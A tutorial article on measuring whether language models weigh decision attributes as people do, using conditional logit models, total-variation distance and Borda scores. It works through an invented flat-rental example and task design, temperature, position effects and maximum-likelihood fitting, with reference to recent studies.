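# Comparing the choices of language models and people with discrete choice models, total-variation distance and Borda scores

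## What is compared when a model's choices are set beside people's

Discrete choice models are statistical models of how someone picks one option from a limited set, such as the bus or the car, or one flat out of several. Economists, psychologists and market researchers have long fitted them to people's choices. More recently, researchers have begun fitting them to the choices of large language models and comparing the results with people's, to find out whether language models weigh the features of a decision as people do. If a language model that helps with a flat search gives more weight to a short commute than to a low rent, while its users do the reverse, it will tend to recommend flats that are closer to work and more expensive than the ones its users would choose.

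A *respondent* is either a person or a language model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings. The same model with another prompt counts as another respondent because it may choose differently. In a *choice task*, the respondent picks one *option* from a set. Options differ in their *attributes*, such as rent, and each attribute has two or more *levels*, such as low and high. *Behavioural alignment* is the degree to which a model's choices resemble those of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The term does not imply that the choices are good. For example, if landlords discriminate when they choose tenants, a model that discriminates in the same way is behaviourally aligned with landlords.

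### Why counting matching answers falls short

Counting how often a model picks what people pick can show close agreement even when the model and the people weigh the options' attributes differently. If one flat is cheaper, quieter and nearer to work than another, nearly everybody will choose it, and so will nearly any model, whichever attribute weighs most with either. A hundred such tasks would show almost perfect agreement but give no information about priorities. Tasks that set a cheap, distant flat against an expensive one close to work are more informative, but even there many different sets of weights lead to the same choice.

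Daniel McFadden, the economist who built the standard choice model, met a version of this problem with people in the 1970s. His team forecast the share of work trips that would be made on BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. As he recounts in Access Magazine, the official forecast was about 15%, his team's was 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But the team had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport, and had therefore underestimated access to the stations by car or bus. McFadden concluded that they were to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". A planner who used the same weights to decide how much parking the stations needed would have got the wrong answer.

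Language models show a similar pattern. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models choices between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Each choice followed a short cue that framed the purchase either as a pleasure (such as a treat after a small reward) or as a practical matter (such as an ordinary purchase with no special reason). Every model chose the premium version more often after a pleasure cue, on average more than twice as often. People are known to shift in the same direction, so all 12 models looked human when judged by their choices alone.

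The researchers then asked whether the cues had changed the weights on price and quality. Theory and earlier experiments with people predict that a pleasure cue makes the chooser less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues could test this on ten of the models (GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not provide the scores needed for the analysis). Both sensitivities moved in the predicted direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. Only one did in 62%, and both moved the wrong way in 12%. Noise is a poor explanation for these results, because the models responded sensibly to both attributes. Doubling the premium product's relative price cut its share by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised the share by 44.

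The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is limited because they took their predictions about people from a theory and past studies, and did not put the same questions to a sample of people. Matching weights would not have proved that a model and a person decide by the same process, since a weight estimated from choices shows only that the respondent behaves as if an attribute mattered that much. Weights are still more informative than a match rate, and Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of accuracy scores in *XChoice*.

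### Values made of weights and chance

Researchers infer weights from choices using what economists call a random utility model. It assumes that an option's value to the respondent is a weighted sum of its attributes, such as rent and commute time, plus a random term, and that the respondent picks the option with the highest value. Given two flats, the respondent picks the one with the higher weighted sum nearly every time if the gap is large, but only slightly more than half the time if it is small. Researchers can therefore observe how often each option is chosen and find the weights that make those choices most likely.

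*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper for that year's Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, traces models of probabilistic choice to the psychologists L. L. Thurstone (1927) and R. Duncan Luce (1959). They treated choice itself as random, so the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. In a 1974 paper, McFadden derived a model of this family from the economic theory of how a population chooses and named it the conditional logit model. He treated each person's choice as fully determined and used the random term to represent what the analyst does not know about the options and the person. The quantity of interest was usually the fraction of a population that chooses each option.

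Both readings apply when a language model is compared with people. If a researcher gives a model the same task fifty times and the answers vary, the variation comes from random sampling of the model's output, which is close to what Thurstone and Luce had in mind. If five hundred people answer the task once each, much of the variation may come from differences in taste, as McFadden assumed. The same equation fits both sets of answers, but its chance term represents different things in each.

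For language models, the equation can be more than an approximation. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) consider a model that must answer with a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. They point out that the rule for selecting that token is exactly the conditional logit, with the model's internal scores for the answer labels in place of utilities. This does not establish what the scores depend on. In their experiments on investment choices, models often gave different weights to identical portfolios when only the label or position changed, a difference that no attribute of the portfolios explains.

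### Three questions to put to the choices

To test whether the attributes matter in the same order in both sets of choices, the researcher fits one choice model to the people's choices and another to the language model's. Each fit gives every attribute a *fitted effect*, the weight that best accounts for the choices. The researcher then ranks the attributes by fitted effect in each fit and compares the two rankings with a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to -1 for reversed ones.

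One way to compare a model with people is by their *choice distributions* on a task, meaning the share of people, or of repeated samples from the model, that choose each option. Total-variation distance measures how far apart two such distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distributions can differ even when the model and people agree on which option is better. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models with people on scenarios with two possible actions. Where people split about evenly, many models chose the same action almost every time, so the shares differed by close to 50 percentage points, the largest gap possible when the human split is even.

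A researcher often ends up with many rankings of attributes, say one for each model, prompt or group of people, and wants a single summary of which attributes rank highest overall. Borda scores, based on a rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century, provide this summary. An attribute earns one point for every attribute ranked below it, and its score is the total across all the rankings. Borda scores summarize the priorities of a whole collection of rankings, whereas a rank correlation measures the agreement between two.

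These measures come from different fields, and there is no established protocol for combining them. Researchers comparing models with people have used different subsets of them, often alongside other measures.

### An example with flats

The small example below applies the three measures to the same invented numbers. Respondents choose between flats that differ on five attributes, each with two levels. The better level is coded 1 and the worse level 0.

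| Attribute | Better level (1) | Worse level (0) | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | low | high | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Commute | short | long | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Quiet | quiet street | noisy street | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Light | bright | dark | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Balcony | yes | no | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each entry in the last three columns is an effect, which is how much the better level adds to a flat's value for that respondent. For the people, a low rent adds twice as much as a quiet street, and a balcony adds almost nothing. Model A's effects are all double the people's, so their order and ratios are the same, but chance has less influence on its choices. Model B has the people's effects for quiet, light and balcony but swaps those for rent and commute, so the commute matters more than the rent. Each model departs from the people in only one way, and which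 departure is detected depends on the measure.

The example is simplified, as published designs often have more levels. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), for instance, describes options by four attributes, each low, medium or high, coded as -1, 0 and 1. The example also uses a single column for people, which stands for a group whose members may disagree a good deal.

### What the comparison is for

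Whether Model A's or Model B's choices are close enough to people's depends on how the model will be used. Published work considers at least three uses, and a result can be good enough for one but not for another.

One use is to audit a model that makes or recommends decisions on people's behalf. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for simplified medical diagnosis, with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model how probable it was that a patient had a given condition and, separately, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They needed both answers because a model may decline to diagnose either because it assigns the disease a low probability or because it gives a lot of weight to avoiding a false alarm. From these answers they estimated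 how much weight each model gave a missed disease relative to a false alarm. They compared this relative weight with the one the model reported when asked and the one a user had told it to apply. All the models did poorly at describing the weights behind their own decisions and at adopting the weights they were given.

An audit of this kind is demanding because it requires the weights themselves to be right. They determine the choices in cases that nobody has checked. A model could miss as many diseases as doctors do, but in the wrong patients. The benchmark also need not be the average person. Yamin and colleagues, for instance, tested steering against costs that a user specifies. Whether matching people is desirable at all is a separate question.

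Survey researchers also want to use models in place of human respondents. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, tried this with conjoint experiments, a type of choice task used in political science. Respondents judge profiles, such as those of immigrants or candidates for office, whose attribute levels vary. The researchers repeated six published studies, with 13 experimental set-ups in total, on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave each simulated respondent the demographic details of a real one and the same profiles to judge.

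In all 13 set-ups, all five models came close to people in how often the chosen profiles contained each attribute level, but none reached the required accuracy in any set-up where the researchers could test predictions of individual choices. The models often got the direction of an attribute's effect right but its size wrong. The average error was frequently larger than 0.05, the median effect in a set of 15 highly cited experiments of this type. For many estimates, switching from one model to another changed the result by more than sampling error would. Hung and colleagues conclude that the accuracy a simulation needs depends on the claim it supports. A rough check on whether a planned survey gives plausible patterns requires little accuracy. An estimate that replaces human data needs the right magnitudes, and a claim about particular respondents requires still greater accuracy.

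They also regard their aggregate results as an upper bound for the models they tested, since the training data may have included the published findings. They deliberately left out more advanced systems because of cost and speed, and they expect that better models could improve on these results.

The last use is to describe a model's own tendencies, with people as a point of reference. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses fitted effects to calculate the monetary value that a model's choices imply for each attribute. People valued each additional floor at about 22 Hong Kong dollars, and the values for every model tested were well below that. The paper treats the gap as information about how the models prioritise attributes, not as an error, so closeness to people does not measure success here. The effects do need to be stable, because one that changes when the options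 swap positions is a poor description of what a model prefers, and all the models in that study favoured one of the two option labels independently of the attributes.

A description of a model's choices can become an audit once someone uses the model to make decisions. Buchanan and Foster found that the models they studied differed enough in their attitude to risk to rank the same portfolios differently, and so to invest the same money differently. They observe that anyone who delegates such a decision to a model also gives authority to the preferences that govern its choices.

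## Designing the choice tasks and collecting the choices

The effects that a discrete choice model estimates depend on the choice tasks. A researcher comparing a language model with people therefore has to give both the same tasks, and choose ones that the two would answer differently if their priorities differed. How the researcher presents the tasks to the model also matters, because it determines what kind of respondent the model is.

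### Attributes and levels

The first decisions are which attributes to vary and which levels to give them. A wider range of levels makes an attribute look more important. Suppose that, for the people in the flat example, every £100 off the monthly rent adds 0.3 to a flat's value. If the two rents are £1,000 and £1,400, the low rent adds 1.2, as in the table, and rent ranks first. If they are £1,000 and £1,200, the low rent adds only 0.6, so rent ties with a quiet street and the commute, at 0.9, ranks first, even though people's tastes haven't changed. A ranking of attributes is therefore a ranking of particular differences, such as £400 of rent and 25 minutes of travel, and a report of the ranking should state those differences.

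Wording can have a similar effect. In the hotel study *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, the description of access to the hotel club was longer than the others and mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. When the researchers shortened it to mention only access, the willingness to pay for the club estimated from Llama 3.3 70B's choices fell from about 1,874 to 864 Hong Kong dollars. Part of that fall may be reasonable, because the longer text described what the club offered. Still, levels should have descriptions of similar length, and people should read the same words as the model.

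### Pairs, larger sets and the number of tasks

Three attributes with two levels each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles (complete descriptions of an option), which make 28 pairs. Five such attributes make 32 profiles and 496 pairs. The hotel study had seven attributes, some with more than two levels, which made 480 profiles and nearly 115,000 pairs. The researchers paired the profiles at random and used each profile once, which gave 240 tasks. A model can easily answer hundreds of tasks, but a person will tire long before that.

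A fractional design uses a subset of the profiles in which the attributes are uncorrelated. For five two-level attributes, the researcher can take all 16 combinations of the first four and set the fifth by a rule, such as giving it the better level whenever an even number of the other four are at their better level. Each level then appears in 8 of the 16 profiles, and each combination of levels of any two attributes appears in 4. This lets the researcher estimate the effect of each attribute separately. If all the cheap flats and none of the expensive ones had a balcony, the researcher could not separate the effect of rent from that of the balcony.

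Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, used such a design to study computer monitors. Their respondents were 200 "customer digital twins", each of which was GPT-5.1 with a searchable store of up to 1,000 posts and comments by one Reddit user. The researchers paired each of 16 monitor profiles with the profile that had the opposite level on all five attributes, and collected 3,200 choices. Panel type made up 32.9% of the summed sizes of the fitted effects, resolution 29.2%, screen size 20.6%, refresh rate 16.0% and aspect ratio 1.4%.

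Mirror pairs are efficient because every task gives information about every attribute, but they cannot show whether the weight of one attribute depends on another. For example, learning whether a balcony is worth more on a quiet street requires comparing two flats on the same street, only one of which has a balcony, and mirror pairs never include this comparison.

Xuan and colleagues also tested the twins on the same monitors in two other formats. When the twins had to rank many profiles at once, the prompts grew long, and the twins often broke the instructions and answered inconsistently. In choice-based tasks, which imitate picking one product from several in a shop, they undervalued some attributes and were less consistent than with pairs. Pairs gave the best results on both consistency and the weighting of attributes. The researchers give no figures for these differences, so the results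 support little more than starting with pairs. Larger sets are still better when the real decision has several options.

The study's evidence that the twins resemble their originals is also weaker than its reported accuracy of 87.73% suggests. That figure comes from 163 questions about single attributes, such as one panel type against another, which the researchers built from the Reddit users' own comparisons. (They count 149 correct answers, which would be 91.4%.) The researchers never asked the users to make the monitor choices themselves.

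### What each kind of pair reveals

In a single-attribute pair, the two flats differ in only one attribute, such as the rent. In the flat example, the people's effects imply that 77% would choose the cheaper flat in a pair that differs in rent, but only 52% would choose the flat with a balcony in a pair that differs in having one. Such pairs confirm the direction of each effect. They can be used to rank the attributes only if the respondent is somewhat inconsistent, because a model that always picks the better level scores 100% on all five attributes.

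Conflict pairs, in which each flat is better on some attribute, establish the order of priorities. One such pair sets a cheap flat with a long commute against an expensive flat with a short one, with everything else equal. The example's effects imply that 57% of people choose the cheap flat, while Model A chooses it in 65% of its samples and Model B in 43%. Model B's majority choice is therefore the expensive flat, which shows that its priorities are reversed. No pair that differs on only one attribute would show this switch.

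A dominated pair contains a flat that is worse on at least one attribute and better on none. By this definition, pairs that differ on only one attribute are also dominated. Of the 496 possible pairs of flats, 211 are dominated, so if pairs were drawn at random, over 40% of the tasks would have an obvious answer. A few are worth including as a check, because a respondent that often picks the worse flat is not choosing by the attributes.

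An opt-out, such as "neither flat", shows whether any of the options is good enough, whereas a forced choice shows only which is better. But a "neither" answer reveals nothing about trade-offs between flats. Models and people may also differ in how readily they decline, which is separate from how they weigh rent.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how much consumer-choice results depend on which attributes differ within a pair. Cherep, Ma and colleagues built shopping agents on 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran more than 80,000 trials in which an agent visited two product pages and put the "best" product in its cart. The main experiment used 50 pairs of products from the same category, with ratings at most 10 percentage points apart and prices at most 50% apart. It crossed these pairs with ten short persuasive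 messages and three conditions (no message, a message on the first product, a message on the second).

When the products differed in both rating and price, the rating usually had the larger effect. For OpenAI's o3, a higher rating raised the chance of choosing a product by 78 percentage points, and a lower price raised it by 15. When the researchers selected new pairs with equal ratings, the effect of a lower price rose from 15 to 83 points for o3 and from 30 to 93 for Llama 4 Maverick. It also rose for most of the other models, but fell from 32.5 to 20.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers also edited the pages to show the same price for both products, the formerly cheaper product lost its advantage, which indicates that the agents had been responding to the price itself.

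The equal-rating trials used different products, which may account for part of the change. The researchers think the agents followed a hierarchy, with price deciding the choice mainly when ratings were tied. If so, a test of only unmatched pairs would understate how strongly price can influence these models' choices, and a test of only matched pairs would overstate it.

Thirty people made 50 decisions each on the unmatched pairs. A higher rating moved their choices by 5 points and a lower price by 9.4, but neither effect was statistically significant. A sample this small can miss moderate effects, and people used a simple two-choice interface while the agents navigated web pages. These two problems probably don't explain the large difference in sensitivity to ratings, but they make it unreliable to say exactly how many times more sensitive the models are.

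In further trials, Cherep and colleagues varied the size of the gaps and found something close to a threshold. Once a product was clearly cheaper, lowering its price further had little effect. Widening the rent gap from £200 to £400 doubles the effect for a respondent who gives every pound the same weight, but hardly changes it for a model with a threshold. The range of levels a researcher picks can therefore create or hide a disagreement between the model and people.

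### What counts as one respondent

Five hundred samples from one model, with one prompt and one set of settings, are 500 observations of a single respondent. More samples give a more precise estimate of that respondent's choice shares, but they cannot measure how much the members of a population disagree.

A model's samples can also vary far less than people's answers. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and a model interpret small words, repeated samples from the model were nearly identical even at settings that are supposed to produce human-like variety. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) asked each of 1,000 personas 15 questions, three times each, in 45,000 separate calls to GPT-5-mini, to separate chance from differences between simulated people. Differences between a persona's three answers to the same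 question can come only from the model's randomness.

Researchers usually make simulated respondents differ by giving each a persona, which is a description of a person included in the prompt. The content of the persona matters a good deal. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, tested this on a survey of 561 people in the UK about home heating. Each person had completed three experiments, on heating technology, retrofitting and ownership, with six tasks per experiment and three options per task. The researchers asked four models to predict the sixth choice in each experiment and varied the prompt in eleven ways. The table gives the share of correct predictions for five of the prompts.

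| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description only | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Five earlier choices | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Demographic details | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Statements of attitudes | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| All three kinds | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

Random guessing would score 0.33, and a mixed logit model, a choice model whose weights vary from person to person, scored 0.60. Adding a person's earlier choices to the prompt helped every language model. Demographic details added almost nothing, and given attitudes alone, three of the four models scored below chance. The models are old, three of them small or dated by 2025 standards, and newer ones may cope better with long prompts. Earlier choices are still plausibly the most useful information, because five choices between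 boilers reveal more about a person's priorities for boilers than age and income do.

Predicting individual choices accurately did not guarantee a realistic overall distribution. All four models chose the gas boiler and the "no retrofit" option less often than people did, whatever the prompt contained. DeepSeek-R1 with the earlier choices came closest, but its distribution still differed significantly from the survey's. "No retrofit" works much like an opt-out, so the models' lower use of it is some evidence that models and people decline at different rates.

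A persona can also determine the model's choices. When the hotel study described the user as a student travelling on as small a budget as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time, so the researchers could not measure any trade-offs. Cherep and colleagues similarly found that a single sentence about the user's priorities largely suppressed the effects of the other attributes. Researchers who want to measure the model's own priorities should leave such sentences out, while those who want to simulate people should give each simulated respondent the details of a real one, as Hung and colleagues did in their conjoint experiments.

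The prompt also has to specify whose decision it is. The hotel study's prompt told the model that it was an assistant deciding for a user, whereas people in a survey choose for themselves. Both framings are legitimate, but they suit different research questions.

### Chat history

People remember earlier tasks, but a model has access to them only if they stay in the conversation. Most of the studies here cleared the conversation after each task, which makes the answers independent of one another and so suits the statistical analysis. Wang and colleagues used a fresh prompt for every prediction and included the person's earlier choices as text, so each prompt contained the person's real answers and none of the model's.

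Keeping the conversation history makes sense if the study is interested in the effect of earlier answers. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) kept the first answer in the conversation when asking the second question, and ran every pair of questions in both orders. With only one order, the influence of the first question could not be separated from the content of the second.

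### Temperature and answer probabilities

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. A temperature of T raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1 (*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, 2026). If a model gives the cheap flat a probability of 70% at temperature 1, it will choose that flat 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 60% of the time at temperature 2. At temperature 0, it always picks the more likely answer.

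Sampling at temperature T divides every effect in a conditional logit by T. A respondent with the people's effects at temperature 1 would therefore have Model A's effects at temperature 0.5, all twice as large and in the same order. This rule holds for a one-token answer, but not when a model reasons before answering, because temperature then affects every step of the reasoning.

Raising the temperature has little effect when a model gives one answer nearly all the probability. A probability of 99.9% falls only to 97% at temperature 2. This explains why answers in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* stayed stable from temperature 0 to 2.

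Other comparisons also suggest that temperature has little effect. Xuan and colleagues saw consistent choices at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports stable averages and spreads across three settings. Hung and colleagues found that changing the model moved the fitted effects much more than changing the temperature did. But temperature mattered more when they compared whole choice distributions. In one study of candidate choice, Llama 3.2 passed the test of similarity to people at 0.5 but failed most versions of it at 0 and 1.

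Some providers do not let researchers choose the temperature. The hotel study left out the GPT-5 family because those models do not accept a temperature of 0. Cherep and colleagues ran OpenAI's reasoning models at 1 and the rest at 0.1, so their 17 models were not all tested under the same conditions. At a temperature of 0, repeating a task adds almost no information, so it is better to run more tasks instead.

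If the provider reveals the probabilities of the answer tokens, a single call gives the whole choice distribution for a one-token answer, with no sampling error. Asking a model to state the probabilities in words is a different measurement. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) collects both sampled answers and stated percentages for the same 500 simulated people and scores the errors of each separately.

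### Refusals and invalid answers

About 5% of the outputs from the two small models in the heating study did not follow the required format. Researchers usually query the model again when this happens. *Marginal Fidelity* allowed up to two more attempts, while *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) appended the faulty answer and a stricter reminder. The reminder changes the prompt, and a model with a different prompt is, strictly speaking, a different respondent. Repeating the original prompt avoids this.

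Dropping refusals and invalid answers is risky when they are concentrated in particular tasks or personas. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that the prompt's framing could determine whether a simulated identity gave any valid answer. An analysis of only the complete cases would then describe a different population from the one the researchers designed. The results should therefore include counts of refusals and invalid answers for each task and persona.

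### Position effects

Many models favour an option because of its position. In Cherep and colleagues' trials, viewing a product first raised GPT-4.1 Nano's chance of choosing it by about 90 percentage points, whatever the product, and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 35 to 54 points. The effect for people was 4 points and not significant. Position mattered more when the products were similar. With matched ratings, 13 of the 17 models showed a significant order effect, mostly in favour of the second product.

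The direction of order effects is hard to predict. GPT-5 leaned towards the first product in pairs but away from it in a smaller experiment with three products. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in the models it tested, but GPT-5-mini leaned 16 points towards the first option when it restated its view freely and 23 points towards the last when it answered yes or no. A correction for order effects measured in one format therefore cannot be applied to another.

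Showing every task in both orders helps correct for position effects, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes this as standard practice. Suppose a respondent has the same effects as the people, except that being listed first adds 1 to a flat's value. In the conflict between rent and commute, this respondent chooses the cheap flat 79% of the time when it comes first and 33% when it comes second. The average is 56%, close to the 57% expected without a position effect, while either order alone would be off by more than 20 percentage points.

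Averaging over the two orders cannot distinguish a model that always picks the first flat from one that is indifferent between the flats, because both average 50% on every task. The researcher should keep the results for the two orders apart so that the regression can include a term for position. The regression in the customer-twin study has an intercept of 0.795, larger than the effect of any attribute, which may mean that the twins favoured one side. Xuan and colleagues do not describe balancing the order, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

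Larger sets soon have too many orders to show them all. Ten options, for example, have over 3.6 million. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a Williams Latin square, a set of ten orders in which each option takes each position once and directly follows every other option once.

### A specification for the flat example

The following design has 31 tasks, few enough for one person to complete. Rent is either £1,000 or £1,400 a month, and the commute is either 20 or 45 minutes. The other attributes have the same levels as in the table for the flat example.

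| Kind of pair | Tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute differs | 5 | Direction of each effect |
| Two attributes conflict, the other three are equal | 10 | Order of every two attributes |
| Mirror images, each flat better on something | 15 | Trade-offs across all five attributes |
| Best possible flat against worst | 1 | Attention check |

Attributes that do not differ within a pair take the worse level in both flats.

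1. Use one text for people and model: "You are looking for a flat to rent. Which of these two flats would you choose?" Describe Flat A and Flat B in five short lines each, always in the same order of attributes, and ask for the letter only. Offer no opt-out.
2. Recruit 200 people from a stated group, such as renters in one city. Give each of them all 31 tasks in random order, and decide at random which flat comes first. This yields 6,200 choices.
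3. Give the model each task in both orders, 20 times each, at temperature 1. This makes 1,240 calls. Start a new conversation for every call, and use no persona.
4. If an answer is invalid, send the identical prompt once more. If the second answer also fails, record it as missing.
5. For every answer, store the task, the order of the flats, the raw text, the choice, the exact model version and the date.

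## Fitting a conditional logit model

The design for the flat example yields 6,200 choices from people and 1,240 from a language model. To fit five effects to each set, the researcher needs a formula for the probability of each choice given any values of the effects, and a way to find the values that fit best.

### From utilities to probabilities

The conditional logit is a random utility model, so the option with the highest utility wins. The utility of option i is

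Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

where Vᵢ is the weighted sum of its attributes and εᵢ is the random term, or noise. In the conditional logit, the noise terms are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below a value e is exp(−exp(−e)).

These assumptions fix the choice probabilities. Suppose the noise of option i takes the value e. Option i then wins if the noise of every other option j is below e + Vᵢ − Vⱼ. Because the draws are independent, the probability of that is the product, over the other options, of exp(−exp(−(e + Vᵢ − Vⱼ))). The next step is to average this product over all possible values of e, weighting each by the Gumbel density exp(−e) × exp(−exp(−e)). With the substitution t = exp(−e), the average becomes the integral of exp(−tS) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/S. Here S is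 the sum of exp(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) over all the options, including i itself. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(Vᵢ) gives

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), for example, applies this formula both to public data from a well-known experiment about which immigrants people would admit and to language models' answers.

In one task, flat 1 has the lower rent, flat 2 has the shorter commute, and the two are otherwise equal. With the people's effects, V is 1.2 for flat 1 and 0.9 for flat 2. The exponentials are 3.32 and 2.46, so the probability of choosing flat 1 is 3.32 / 5.78 = 0.574. Dividing the numerator and denominator by 3.32 gives 1/(1 + exp(−0.3)), where 0.3 is the difference between the two values of V.

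With two options, the conditional logit is a logistic regression on the differences between the options' attributes, with no intercept. If a respondent chooses flat 1 over flat 2 with probability 0.574, swapping the labels must change the probability of choosing flat 1 to 0.426. An intercept would break this symmetry by favouring whichever flat comes first.

Some respondents favour whichever flat is listed first, and a position term, an intercept for being listed first, measures how strongly. The earlier respondent chose the cheap flat 79% of the time when it came first and 33% when it came second. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability of choosing the cheap flat, are 1.3 and −0.7. Half their sum is 0.3, the true gap between rent and commute, and half their difference is 1, the position effect. A fit without the position term uses only the average share of 56%, whose log-odds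 are 0.24. Showing both orders therefore gives the correct direction, but the estimated gap is still about a fifth too small unless the model includes position.

### Characteristics of the chooser

Textbooks often reserve the name "multinomial logit" for a different model, in which the predictors describe the respondent. For example, age might predict whether someone travels by car, bus or train. A person's age is the same for every option, so the model needs a separate age effect for each option except the reference. The conditional logit instead has one effect per attribute, which applies to every option.

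A respondent's age cannot enter a conditional logit on its own, because it adds the same amount to the utility of both flats and cancels out. It can enter only in combination with an attribute, for example as an extra effect of rent for people under 30. Papers do not always distinguish "conditional logit" from "multinomial logit". Both *Digital Gatekeepers* and *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* call their models multinomial logits although the predictors are attributes of the options, so it is safer to check the equation than to rely on the name.

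### What maximum likelihood matches

The log-likelihood is the sum, over all observed choices, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen option:

LL = Σ [V(chosen) − ln Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)]

The maximum likelihood estimates are the effects that maximize this sum. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each effect is zero, which means that each attribute's total across the options respondents chose equals its expected total under the model.

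A small invented data set illustrates the condition. Two hundred people answer three tasks, all with a noisy street, a dark flat and no balcony.

| Task | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Chose flat 1 | Chose flat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent against commute | low rent, long commute | high rent, short commute | 115 | 85 |
| Rent only | low rent, long commute | high rent, long commute | 154 | 46 |
| Commute only | high rent, short commute | high rent, long commute | 142 | 58 |

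People chose a low-rent flat 115 + 154 = 269 times and a short-commute flat 85 + 142 = 227 times. With effects of 1.2 for rent and 0.9 for the commute, the model's expected counts are 268.6 and 227.3. The expected and observed counts match exactly at 1.204 and 0.899, so these are the maximum-likelihood estimates. They could not be estimated from the first task alone, because choices in that task depend only on the difference between the two effects.

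The condition also means that, for a given set of tasks, the estimates depend only on the attribute totals. Two respondents with the same totals get identical estimated effects, even if they chose differently in individual tasks and the model describes one of them badly. The estimates alone do not show how well the model fits, so the checks below are also needed.

### Preparing the data and running the fit

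Most software takes one row per option, so the people's 6,200 choices become 12,400 rows. Each row holds the respondent, the task, the option's attribute levels and position, and a 1 if the respondent chose that option or a 0 if not. When each choice is between two options, using one row per choice with the differences between their attributes gives the same result.

An attribute with three levels usually takes two columns, each marking one level with a 1, and the remaining level serves as the reference. A numerical attribute such as rent can instead enter as a single number, which assumes that each extra £100 has the same effect. The size of an estimated effect depends on the coding. If the better level of a two-level attribute is coded as 1 and the worse as −1 instead of 0, the estimated effect halves. The attributes therefore need the same coding for people and the language model if their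 effects are to be compared.

The estimates are easy to find because the log-likelihood has a single peak, as long as the choices do not separate (discussed below) and no attribute duplicates another. The hotel researchers chose a conditional logit over a mixed logit and fitted it with the Python package xlogit, using BFGS, a standard hill-climbing algorithm.

Ordinary standard errors assume that every choice is independent. When each person answers 31 tasks, one person's choices are related, because someone who cares unusually strongly about rent will repeatedly choose the cheap flat. Clustering the standard errors by person allows for this. A language model with one prompt is a single respondent, so the researcher should cluster by task instead. Any error in the fitted model's predictions for a task affects all 40 answers to it, so 1,240 answers to 31 tasks contain much less information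 than 1,240 answers to different tasks. With only 31 clusters, the clustered standard errors are themselves rough.

### Checking that the attributes simply add up

The model assumes that a balcony is worth the same on a quiet street as on a noisy one. Researchers can test this kind of assumption by predicting choices in tasks they did not use to fit the model. In the flat design, they can fit the model to the 15 tasks whose options differ in one or two attributes and predict choices in the 15 mirror pairs.

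One mirror pair sets a cheap, bright flat (1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5) against a quiet one with a short commute and a balcony (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.6). With the people's effects, the model predicts that 47.5% will choose the cheap flat. If a balcony is worth an extra 0.4 on a quiet street, the actual share will be only about 38%. This gap of nearly 10 percentage points would be noticeable with 200 people, because the standard error of the share is about 3.5 points. The share of individual answers predicted correctly is a poorer test, because even a perfect model gets only 57% right in the task that sets rent against commute.

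If the predictions fail, the researcher can add an interaction, a column that multiplies two attributes. The researcher can use the 31 tasks to detect that additivity fails, but not to estimate each interaction separately, so this step may need new tasks, such as a choice between two quiet flats, only one of which has a balcony.

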